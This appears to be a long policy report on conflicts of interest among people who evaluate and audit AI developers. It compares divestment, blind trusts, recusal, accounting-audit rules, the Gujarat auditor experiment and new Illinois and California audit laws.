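When an American official has a conflict, the government's ethics staff can negotiate a remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Disclosure* lists recusal, divestiture, resignation, a waiver (written permission to work on the matter anyway) and a blind or diversified trust. The table applies recusal, divestiture and both kinds of trust to the imaginary researcher who left Anthropic for an evaluator and whose remaining shares grew to about $5 million. It also includes a gift to a relative, which people sometimes present as divestment.

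| What the researcher does | Financial interest that remains | What an outsider could check | Cost to the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the shares | None, if the buyer pays a fixed price at once | Dated confirmation from Anthropic or a broker | Tax on the gain, and any later rise in the price |
| Donates them | None personally, though the charity may keep them | A statement from the charity | $5 million, less any tax deduction |
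| Forfeits them | None | Confirmation from Anthropic | $5 million |
| Gives them to a relative | The family still gains if Anthropic does well | Very little, because family finances are private | Little, if the family shares its money |
| Puts them in a blind trust | All of it until the trustee sells | The trust agreement and a notice of sale | Fees and loss of control |
| Keeps them and recuses herself | All of it | A published promise and records of who did the work | No money, but she misses the work |

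Someone who sells her shares in a start-up may still have a financial interest in its success. She might accept payment in instalments, be promised a bonus if the company later does well, or keep a right to buy the shares back. A useful confirmation of the sale would therefore rule out these arrangements as well as give the date.

The recipient matters most in a donation. If the researcher gave her Anthropic shares to the evaluator she works for, she would turn a personal conflict into an institutional one, and her colleagues could no longer take over the work for her. A gift to a hospital that sold the shares the next day would avoid this problem.

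Forfeiture is the most expensive option and leaves the least doubt. It is easiest before shares vest, because the employee only has to resign, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. Handing back vested shares requires the company to accept them.

### Blind trusts and recusal

An official who sets up a blind trust transfers investments to an independent trustee, who manages them without telling the official what the trust owns. The Congressional Research Service's *The Use of Blind Trusts By Federal Officials* explains that the trust becomes blind only gradually, as the trustee sells the original investments and buys others. The federal regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, therefore keeps applying conflict-of-interest law to each original asset until the trustee reports that the trust no longer holds it or that it is worth less than $1,000.

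A trust suits someone with 40 shareholdings that a trustee can sell within weeks. It does very little for a researcher whose one large asset is Anthropic stock that she cannot sell until spring 2027. The trustee cannot sell the stock either, so she knows the trust still holds it, and she can look up its price every day. A diversified trust would not help, because it accepts only investments that the owner could readily sell.

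Her position would hardly improve while the trustee was selling the shares. Under the Office of Government Ethics (2025) model agreement, the trustee tells her only when an original holding has been completely disposed of or its value has fallen below $1,000. Even if the trustee had sold 90% of the shares, she would still have to assume that she owned them all. Once she learned that they were all gone, she would be in much the same position as if she had sold them herself.

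A trustee could still be useful for deciding when to sell. An evaluator working inside a listed developer may hear about a serious problem before investors do, and selling her shares that week would invite suspicion of insider dealing. A trustee who sells on a timetable fixed in advance protects her from that accusation, but doesn't make her assessment of the developer more impartial before the shares are sold.

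Recusal deals with the same waiting period more directly, because she keeps the shares but takes no part in work that could affect them. It costs her nothing and can start the same day. But it is hard to verify, because she can still give colleagues her opinion informally. American officials, though, make promises that outsiders can read. In an ethics agreement that the Office of Government Ethics published, a nominee for US Chief Technology Officer promised not to participate "personally and substantially" in any matter that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests, unless they had a waiver or exemption. A journalist can compare that promise with the meetings the official later attends. Evaluators could publish similar promises along with the names of the people who worked on each report.

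Recusal works badly for leaders because the staff who take over know what their boss owns. Hendrycks could have left SB 1047 to the lawyers at the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, but he ran the Center, and legislators wanted his expertise. Divesting was the better choice if he wanted to keep campaigning.

### Gray Swan before and after

Once Hendrycks owned none of Gray Swan, the bill could not make him richer by raising the company's value. The table applies the five independence threats to his position before he agreed to divest in July 2024 and after he had given up the whole stake.

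| Threat | With the stake | Without the stake, as an unpaid adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | His shares could rise if the bill increased demand for testing | No gain from the shares; the company's success could still help his reputation |
| Self-review | His Center could not assess Gray Swan's products without judging a company he had helped to build | The same, and any new advice he gave would add to the work he could not judge impartially |
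| Advocacy | He promoted the bill and answered critics of the company | He could still speak for both, with less to gain |
| Familiarity | He had founded the company with close colleagues | He continued to advise the same colleagues |
| Intimidation | Customers who opposed the bill could reduce the value of his shares | They could no longer cost him money this way, though the company could end his advisory role |

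The divestment addressed the critics' charge, which was about money, but did much less about self-review and familiarity. These mattered little in the debate over SB 1047 because nobody had asked the Center to assess Gray Swan. They would matter a great deal if the Center ever ranked security products or advised the state on which testing companies to accredit.

Not all of Hendrycks's remaining ties gave him a reason to support SB 1047. In August 2024 Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined the board of OpenAI, which opposed the bill. If Hendrycks had wanted to please his colleague, he might have had a reason to campaign less hard for it.

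The divestment may also have obscured Hendrycks's connection to Gray Swan, which he helped found. In the LessWrong discussion *Zico Kolter Joins OpenAI's Board of Directors*, one user was confused that the company's website listed Hendrycks as an adviser, and someone replied that the divestment might explain it.

Very little is public about what happened to Hendrycks's shares. Gray Swan announced that he "has decided to divest his entire financial stake", and Fortune (2024) reported a post in which he said he would divest. Both statements describe an intention. Astral Codex Ten later wrote that he "gave away" his equity, but used the vaguer word "divested" in the footnote that corrected its value. None of these accounts gives a date, a price or a recipient.

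Hendrycks may have returned his shares to Gray Swan, sold them to another founder or donated them. If he had donated them to the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit he ran would have owned part of a company that might profit from the nonprofit's campaign. There is no evidence that he did this, and Gray Swan could rule it out in a sentence without revealing the price of any sale. Until Gray Swan or Hendrycks rules it out, outsiders have good reason to believe that he gave up the stake but cannot confirm how completely he ended his interest.

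Divestment could not remove any influence the stake had on his testimony three weeks earlier. But legislators still had several weeks before the final vote to discount that testimony or ask him about it. They would not have had that time if critics had not noticed the stake until September.

### The rules for American officials

Federal law gives officials a stronger reason to divest than bad publicity does. The main statute, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (U.S. Code, 2009; 18 U.S.C. 208), makes it a crime for an executive branch official to participate personally and substantially in a matter in which the official knowingly has a financial interest. Officials don't have to sell their shares, and can instead stay out of the matter or ask for a waiver.

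The statute also attributes to the official the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, and any organisation the official serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee. Giving shares to a husband or to one's own nonprofit would therefore not remove the conflict, although giving them to an adult son could. The rule also covers the interests of a company with which the official is negotiating a job. An evaluator who adopted that provision would have to stop assessing OpenAI as soon as she began discussing a job there, even if she owned none of its shares.

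Some holdings are too small to require divestment. Officials can generally work on a matter involving a company if they, their spouse and their minor children together own no more than $15,000 of its publicly traded shares. Diversified funds are exempt, and the limit for holdings in funds that concentrate on one industry is $50,000. AI evaluators need some such exemption. Ordinary pension funds own shares in Alphabet and Microsoft, so a ban on every indirect interest would exclude almost anyone with a pension.

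The $15,000 exemption does not cover private companies. An official with $10,000 of Anthropic shares can now use the exemption to work on a matter about Anthropic, but could not have done so before the company listed in November 2026. Excluding private companies makes sense because nobody can be sure what a private stake is worth or sell it quickly if its value jumps.

Officials who have to sell may get help with tax. Under the U.S. Code's *26 U.S.C. § 1043*, someone with a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics can postpone tax on the gain by reinvesting the proceeds within 60 days in approved property, such as government bonds or diversified funds. If the researcher with $5 million of Anthropic shares had paid almost nothing for them and faced a 24% tax rate, an ordinary sale would leave her with:

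**$5.0 million × (1 − 0.24) = $3.8 million**

An eligible official could reinvest the full $5 million and pay the tax when selling the new investments. An employee of a nonprofit evaluator cannot defer the tax this way, so a demand to divest is harsher for METR's staff than for a regulator's. The extra burden is partly a matter of timing, though, because the researcher would owe tax whenever she sold.

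Prosecutors seldom use the criminal statute. TRAC Reports, which compiles federal enforcement records, listed two prosecutions under it in the 2026 fiscal year, according to an August 2026 copy of its page. The low number is poor evidence of how well the law works, because officials could be complying or violators could be going uncaught. The law probably has its main effect before any prosecution, when officials and ethics lawyers decide what to sell.

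### David Sacks's sales and waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while remaining a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He was a special government employee, a temporary official who may work no more than 130 days a year. Senator Warren's office (2025) argued in a letter that such employees have more flexible ethics rules because their service is meant to be short. They are also ineligible for the tax deferral, so Sacks could not use it to reduce the cost of selling.

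Weiss (2025) reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that David Sacks and his firm, Craft, sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. In June 2025, Axios (2025) reported on a White House memo indicating that he was also divesting from large AI companies, including xAI and Meta.

Sacks later said on his podcast that he had sold his xAI shares in February or March, before joining the administration (Haider, 2026, *Trump's AI, Crypto Czar David Sacks Divests Stake In xAI*). He had also given up what he called a small stake in Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. xAI had since raised money at twice its previous valuation. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist who co-hosts the podcast, estimated that government service would eventually cost Sacks more than $1 billion.

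These forgone gains count in Sacks's favour. If he had kept the xAI shares, he would have profited while advising the president on matters that affected xAI. But the billion-dollar figure is a friend's forecast, and the dates of his sales are uncertain. A White House memo of 5 March 2025 already addressed him as a special adviser, so a sale later that month would have come after he joined. According to *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), a New York Times investigation, his public filings omit the sale dates and the value of his remaining stakes in AI and cryptocurrency companies.

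Those remaining stakes are the larger problem. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reported that he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. Selling xAI removed a reason to favour Musk's company over its rivals, but Sacks still had a reason to favour the industry. In December 2025 he helped shape an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and an order that broad could help hundreds of companies he still had a stake in.

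The White House dealt with the remaining interests through waivers. In one, it acknowledged that Sacks could affect the value of his cryptocurrency investments but judged them too small a part of his wealth to influence him. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter about this waiver (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), his stakes in private cryptocurrency companies made up under 3.8% of his investment assets. For someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8% would be $38 million, more than 2,500 times the $15,000 exemption. The percentage is relevant, because a billionaire may care less than most people about an extra $1 million, but it is a weak reason to treat $38 million as negligible.

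Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising investments at substantial cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. Warren's letter casts some doubt on how much that approval meant, because according to the cryptocurrency waiver, the decision was ultimately the White House's. She also argued that the public could not check the waiver's figures without seeing Sacks's confidential financial disclosure.

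None of this establishes that Sacks's investments determined his policies, since an adviser with no shares might have wanted the same executive order. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist and a fierce opponent of Sacks's approach to AI, said he objected more to Sacks's judgement than to his conflicts of interest.

By July 2026 Sacks had left the post and was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government. The criminal statute has a separate exemption for special government employees on such advisory committees. The appointing official can certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict, even if the financial interest is large.

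Hendrycks's divestment was smaller than Sacks's and less well documented, but it more closely matched the conflict of interest at issue. The complaint about SB 1047 concerned his stake in one company, and he agreed to give up all of it. Sacks sold his most conspicuous AI holdings but kept hundreds of others while advising on the whole industry.

### The 2005 rules at the National Institutes of Health

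In 2005, after a scandal over payments from drug companies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, imposed strict conflict-of-interest rules on its staff. It banned them from consulting for drug, biotechnology and medical device companies, among others. According to NIH's announcement of the final rules, senior employees, their spouses and their minor children also had to sell any holding above $15,000 in a company that the agency's work substantially affected. Other staff had to sell only if a review found that a holding would impede their work.

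A February draft of NIH's shareholding rule would have made about 6,000 scientists sell all their pharmaceutical shares, but the final version applied automatically to only the 200 most senior employees, Applied Clinical Trials reported. NIH reasoned that people who make important research decisions should meet a higher standard.

Many NIH scientists disliked the rules. An early staff survey found that nearly 40% of tenured and tenure-track scientists had looked for other jobs or considered it, according to California Healthline's *NIH Ethics Rules Affect Retention*. Raynard Kington, then the agency's principal deputy director, said managers would argue for changing them if they found objective evidence that the rules harmed recruitment and retention, "but we're not there yet". Ezekiel Emanuel, an NIH bioethicist, objected that the consulting ban went far beyond what was needed to prevent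 conflicts. Leo Furcht, who led a federation of biology societies, defended the rules in The Scientist by asking how the public would feel if Defense Department employees consulted for defence contractors.

To measure what had changed, Zinner, DesRoches and colleagues (2010), in *Tightening Conflict-of-Interest Policies*, sent questionnaires to 900 NIH research faculty in late 2008 and early 2009, and about 70% replied. They also compared publication rates.

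| Measure | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists with any industry relationship | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| Scientists who consulted for industry | 33.1% | 7.8% |
| Scientists on an industry scientific advisory board | 31.5% | 16.0% |
| Articles per researcher per year | 5.29 | 5.26 |

The rules reduced ties to industry, and the scientists published about as much as before. But 80% of respondents thought the rules were too restrictive, 77% thought they hindered the agency's mission, and only 45% thought they had improved public trust.

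These results offer some reassurance that strict rules will not stop good researchers from working, but they have limits. The survey missed scientists who had already left because of the rules. Article counts also do not measure whether the articles' conclusions became less favourable to industry, which was the purpose of the rules. And because the consulting ban and the shareholding limit were introduced together, the survey cannot isolate the effect of making people sell shares. The largest fall was in consulting, which the agency had banned outright.

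Evaluators might also find it harder than NIH to keep their staff. A medical researcher who left NIH gave up a secure job at a leading research agency. An analyst who leaves METR can join a developer, do similar work and receive shares that may be worth millions. But NIH imposed its rules on people who had made their financial plans under the old ones. An evaluator that requires divestment from the start can tell applicants before they accept the job and give them time to sell.

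### When divestment is enough

People who divest can also get more credit than they deserve. Astral Codex Ten wrote that Hendrycks had a reputation for being "incorruptible", and initially supported this with the $20 million figure, which referred to the xAI shares he says he refused, not the stake he gave up. Giving up a stake of unknown value after critics complain is a sensible response to a conflict, but it is much weaker evidence of character than refusing $20 million would be. Readers who hear only about what he gave up may not think to ask about the advisory role he kept.

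Divestment is enough when a person's only significant tie is a financial stake and they give up all of it before the work begins. The price must not depend on the company's later success, and the shares must not go to a close relative or the person's own employer. An engineer who sells her last OpenAI shares and later joins an evaluator's biology team, to test systems she never worked on, would probably meet this standard. The evaluator should take ordinary care in assigning her work because she would still have former colleagues at OpenAI, but it should not count her old shareholding against her.

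Divestment is not enough for someone who keeps an influential role at the company, and it cannot repair a judgement already made. If an analyst wrote a favourable safety report while owning the developer's shares, selling them afterwards would protect only her next report, and someone without a stake should check the first one. Staff also cannot solve an institutional conflict by selling their own shares. METR, for example, would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models. For a founder of a company like Apollo or Goodfire, the conflicting shares are in the evaluator itself, so selling them would mean giving up part of the business.

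An evaluator could hire former Anthropic employees now even if they cannot sell their shares until spring 2027, keep them off work on Anthropic and its direct competitors until they sell, and set a deadline for the sale. The restriction covers competitors because a damaging report on OpenAI could raise the value of Anthropic's shares. An evaluator that tests only the leading developers' models would have little useful work for such a recruit, and might do better to delay the start date until the shares are sold.

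## Rules that separate evaluators from the companies they assess

An evaluator whose staff have sold all their shares can still depend on the developer that hires it. Reducing that dependence takes rules about who appoints the evaluator, who pays it, what else it can sell to the developer, and how soon people can move between the two organisations. American accountants have worked under such rules for more than 20 years. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws setting similar rules for AI auditors.

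### What changed after Enron

In 2000, the year before it collapsed, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen. An Andersen partner who challenged Enron's accounts therefore risked losing both sets of fees and had to confront a former colleague.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers the auditors of companies listed on American stock markets. An audit firm cannot keep a client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit. These bans are mainly meant to prevent self-review, where a firm checks figures it helped to produce. They also reduce self-interest, since the client has fewer contracts it can threaten to cancel. The firm cannot provide legal services to the client either, because that would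 make it the client's advocate. It can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves, and consulting to companies it does not audit.

Rotation rules are meant to keep auditors from becoming too familiar with the companies they audit. In the United States, the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand over after five years. The firm can stay for decades, so a new partner works with the old one's colleagues and faces an awkward choice if the firm turns out to have missed something for years. American regulators considered making companies change firms as well, but dropped the idea after strong opposition. The European Union requires companies to change firms, usually after ten years, though countries can allow extensions.

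The Act's cooling-off period is also meant to limit familiarity and the self-interest of auditors who hope for a job with the client. A firm cannot audit a company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on its audit at the firm during the previous year. The rule covers only a few senior posts, so a junior auditor can still move to a client's finance department.

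The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects a sample of each firm's audits and can fine firms or bar them from doing such audits. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members. Inspection is the best protection against intimidation, because an auditor who gives in to a client may be caught by an inspector.

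Even under these rules, the company still chooses and pays its auditor. The Act moved the decision from executives to a committee of independent directors, who have less to fear from a strict audit of the executives' work. But an audit firm with a reputation for being difficult may still lose business.

An AI developer could voluntarily copy this part of the Act. For example, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could appoint the company's outside evaluators, instead of leaving that to managers whose work the evaluators will judge. Christiano, who sits on that committee, would have to stay out of decisions about METR, which grew out of the organisation he founded.

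### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The most useful evidence on what happens when a client stops choosing and paying its auditor comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat required its more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired its own auditor, often for a fee too low to cover careful measurement.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system. The other 240 hired auditors as before.

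In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover honest work. Independent engineers then revisited some plants and repeated the auditor's measurements, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their readings.

The researchers took independent measurements in both groups to check the auditors' reports against actual emissions. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in smoke, when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

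Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Many of them worked in both systems and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the old system's false reports came largely from its incentives rather than from a few dishonest auditors.

The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants in the old system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The average improvement was modest, but the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear once the regulator received accurate reports, made the largest cuts.

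The main limitation is that the researchers tested random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from each.

### What AI could borrow

Central payment would be the easiest rule to carry over to AI. Developers could pay into a fund that hires evaluators at a fixed rate, so an evaluator wouldn't lose fees by annoying a developer. Donor funding can achieve something similar, as it does at METR, although the donors may own shares in developers.

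Back-checks might even work better for AI than for factories. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, whereas a developer can save a version of a model and let a second evaluator repeat the first one's tests on it. Suppose the second evaluator repeats a randomly chosen fifth of the tests, and the first has shaded the results of five of them. The chance that the back-check includes at least one of the five is:

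**1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67%**

An evaluator with a reputation to protect would not want to take that risk. But a back-check catches only wrong results, not an evaluator who chose easy tests or described an honest result too favorably. Evidence from medical research suggests these are the likelier problems. To catch these, the second evaluator would also have to review some of the first one's choices and wording. It would need the same confidential access, so more outsiders would know the developer's secrets.

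Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat's regulator had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and evaluators specialise. SecureBio can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be poorly suited to investigating a training run. A lottery might therefore have only two or three qualified evaluators to draw from for a given topic, one of them already working for the developer. It would still reduce the evaluator's incentive to please the developer, because a lenient report would no longer win the next contract.

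Two other features of the experiment have no good equivalent in AI. The Gujarat auditors measured a quantity with a legal limit, so everyone agreed on what a false report was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage, Dreksler and their co-authors, notes that AI still has no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed auditing criteria. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish a plant after a bad report. If nobody acts on an AI evaluator's findings, more truthful findings give developers little reason to change.

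### How the specialists would separate the parties

Brundage and colleagues would ban direct equity only for lead auditors, who take responsibility for an audit's conclusions. Lead auditors would disclose indirect interests, and everyone else on the audit would disclose any shares in the developer. Brundage and colleagues limit the ban because many people who understand advanced AI own shares in a developer, and excluding all of them could leave too few auditors.

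The proposal treats former employees in a similar way. It favours cooling-off periods in both directions, but where a long one would exclude too many people, someone who had recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task. The paper acknowledges the risk that a conflicted subcontractor would do the real work while the lead auditor was in charge in name only. It suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

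This is a sensible compromise for someone who runs tests that other people have designed. It is too lenient for anyone who chooses the tests or words the findings, because even an honest lead auditor may not notice a slight bias in either. The ban should cover everyone with such discretion, whatever their title. This would disqualify only a few more people, since most of an audit team's work is more routine.

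The paper also recommends that audit firms avoid relying on one client for a material share of their revenue. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Suppose an evaluator has five developers as clients, and each pays it $1 million a year. Each then supplies 20% of its income. To meet a 15% limit, the evaluator's total income would have to reach:

**$1 million ÷ 0.15 ≈ $6.7 million**

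The evaluator would need $1.7 million more from other sources, or $5 million under a 10% limit. It could raise this by auditing smaller AI companies, but it might also be tempted to sell products to developers, which would replace one conflict of interest with another. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit.

Developers' fear of leaks could lead to rules that make evaluators less independent. A ban on working at two developers at once was under discussion in October. If it applied to a whole organisation, a fee-charging evaluator would depend on a single developer for nearly all its income from this work. Applying it to individual staff, as METR does with its separate team at Anthropic, protects most of the secrets without creating that dependence.

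The paper lists several ways to fund audits without fees from the developer, including payments from insurers or business customers, a pool run by a regulator, and a levy on the industry. It doesn't recommend any of them yet, but calls for progress by the end of 2026. It presents insurers and regulators most favorably. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses money, so it should want an accurate audit.

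That argument has a weakness, because an insurance policy caps the insurer's losses. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than the cap, and the insurer would have no financial reason to care about the excess. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents. Others work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became common. The paper states that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it, and anyone can check the reasoning about insurers. But a legislator choosing a payment model should also consult people with no financial stake in the choice.

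### A common fund

Pooled funding is the closest proposal to the Gujarat design. In their 2025 plan, Koivula and Tlaie suggest that developers contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to an assessment fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period with one company. They estimate that a leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large listed American companies pay for a financial audit. Four companies paying $50 million each would provide $200 million a year, nearly three times the $71 million in commitments that METR recently raised.

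The plan's hardest problem is who would run the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start it and provide the initial money. An independent nonprofit would then administer it with advice from industry and civil society. This would stop OpenAI from picking its own assessor, but developers as a group might still prefer assessors who caused little trouble, and a developer that disliked the results could stop contributing. The American accounting board is in a stronger position because companies must pay its fee and do not appoint its members.

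A fund would not solve the problem of access either, because an assessor it paid would still need the developer to share an unreleased model and could still fear exclusion next time. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for reporting interference, along with penalties for companies that retaliate. A regulator could fine a company for retaliating, but a voluntary fund could do little more than publicise it.

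### The evaluators' own conditions

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* set out what its signatories wanted from developers. More than 200 researchers had signed the letter by October, according to Reuters, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

The first of the five conditions is independence. A developer should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest.

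Developers should also embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's own staff. This would help with shared blind spots, provided the evaluators did not all use the same methods.

The conditions on transparency would let evaluators speak directly to a developer's board and publish both findings and evidence. The developer could request redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security. Anthropic's redaction of most of METR's best evidence in November might have met this condition, because the company argued that the evidence would reveal how to speed up AI development. Even a narrow list of permitted reasons could therefore allow a developer to withhold the most important findings.

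The letter also calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report, and for access equal to that of the company's highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo falls short of this access because it limits whom Apollo can talk to and what it can publish from those conversations. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes much closer.

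The letter is stronger on access and publication than on personal conflicts. It does not ban staff from owning shares in the developer, sets no cooling-off period, and lets the developer choose the evaluator. Many signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would benefit from better access and secure funding but might find bans on owning shares and changing jobs burdensome. The letter describes its list as incomplete, so these omissions do not mean the signatories opposed such rules.

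### What the laws require

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large AI developers to have yearly audits. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *Big tech, meet big oversight*, an overview by the law firm McDonald Hopkins. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 at the earliest, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden.

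Under the text passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the developer hires the auditor and can pay it, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Neither the developer nor the auditor can have a financial interest in the other. The audit report must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest, explain how the auditor manages conflicts, and carry the lead auditor's signature. A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

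The ban on financial interests clearly applies when a developer owns part of an audit firm. It is less clear whether it applies when an analyst at the firm owns shares in the developer, because the ban refers to the "third party" that the developer retains, which would normally be the firm. The audit report would at least have to disclose her shares. Disclosure is a weak remedy if she holds $5 million of Anthropic stock, and the legislature could fix this by extending the ban to staff who work on the audit.

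The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer publishes, but the developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) found no explicit right for any state body to see the full version. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request an unredacted copy. Officials who cannot read the redacted passages will find it hard to tell whether an auditor has been lenient.

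California's AB 1405 has much more detailed rules on conflicts. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register with a state agency. Under the final text, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, a registered auditor cannot audit a company with which it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee alone does not count as such a relationship.

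The California law also bans self-review: auditors cannot evaluate any system or control that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company. If OpenAI bought Apollo's monitoring tool, the law would bar Apollo from auditing that part of OpenAI's safeguards. Goodfire would face the same restriction on any training run it had helped repair.

The legislature weakened the rules on changing jobs before passing the bill. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final one only stops them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job while they are taking part in the audit. An analyst could finish an audit of OpenAI on Friday and ask it for a job on Monday, and she would know this while writing her report. A 12-month ban would have been hard on people with few possible employers, but three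 or six months would have been a reasonable compromise.

For 12 months after leaving a company, a person cannot join an audit of it if their job there gave them a material part in the subject of the audit. A former OpenAI salesperson could join an audit of OpenAI's safety tests immediately, but a researcher who had worked on those tests would have to wait. The rule is fairly precise in stopping people from reviewing their own work, but does much less about their familiarity with the company. Accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead of those listed in the law.

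SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September on the day AB 1405 received final approval, creates a voluntary scheme. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the bill, described it as a flexible framework. By 2028 a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations can take payment from the companies they assess, at market rates and regardless of the result. They must also report each year any changes in their funding that bear on their independence.

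Assessment under SB 813 is voluntary for developers. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to one of the scheme's standards is relevant but not conclusive evidence. That could persuade developers to take part, but it also gives them a reason to look for the most accommodating organisation on the state's list.

Illinois therefore requires audits but has fairly limited rules on conflicts of interest. California's rules are stricter, but neither of its two new laws requires a developer to hire an auditor. A developer with an Illinois audit due in 2028 could hire an auditor who would not meet California's standard.

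In the European Union, developers can sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta had not signed by January 2026. Brundage and colleagues explain that signatories must have independent outside evaluations unless they cannot find qualified assessors. That exception is understandable while there are so few assessors, but it could reward a developer for deciding that nobody was qualified, unless the EU's AI Office checked how hard the developer had looked.

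The White House accord of September 2026 is even weaker. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters found that the one-page document did not explain how the reviews should work. Congress may eventually go further. By July, a bipartisan pair of federal legislators had released a discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", which DLA Piper cited as a sign that independent audits were being considered beyond Illinois.

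The table compares these instruments with American financial auditing, the Gujarat experiment and the two specialist proposals.

| Rules | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Are shares in the company barred? | Is there a cooling-off period? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US financial auditing | Independent directors of the company | The company | Yes, for the firm and staff involved in the audit | One year before audit staff can take top finance jobs without disqualifying their old firm |
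| Gujarat experiment | Random assignment | A central pool | Not the subject of the test | Not the subject of the test |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result | Yes, for the audit firm; staff disclose conflicts | None in the audit clause |
| California AB 1405 | Not specified | Not specified; reasonable fees allowed | Yes, if they would reasonably be expected to impair independence | 12 months after leaving the company, for people who worked on the subject; no wait after an audit |
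| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an assessment | The developer may pay, regardless of the result | No specific ban; conflict criteria due by 2028 | None specified |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Not specified | No specific ban | None specified |
| White House accord | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Brundage and colleagues | Standard terms to stop developers shopping around | No model chosen; alternatives to developers' fees wanted | Yes, for lead auditors; others disclose | Yes, in both directions, with exceptions |
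| AI Evaluator Forum | The developer | Not specified; never according to findings | No specific ban; disclose and mitigate conflicts | None specified |

Accenture is both Anthropic's evaluator and its business partner, and whether a rule would bar this depends on its wording. Illinois bars a financial interest in the other party, and a commercial partnership does not clearly count as one. California's ban covers business relationships, so it would apply if a reasonable person would expect this one to impair Accenture's judgement. The Forum's condition against "other significant commercial business" would probably exclude Accenture.

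These rules cover people who audit developers. They would not have applied to Hendrycks when he held a stake in Gray Swan and campaigned for SB 1047, a bill that would have created work for auditors. California could cover such campaigners by requiring a bill's sponsors to declare any holdings in companies that the bill would probably help.

### What separation costs

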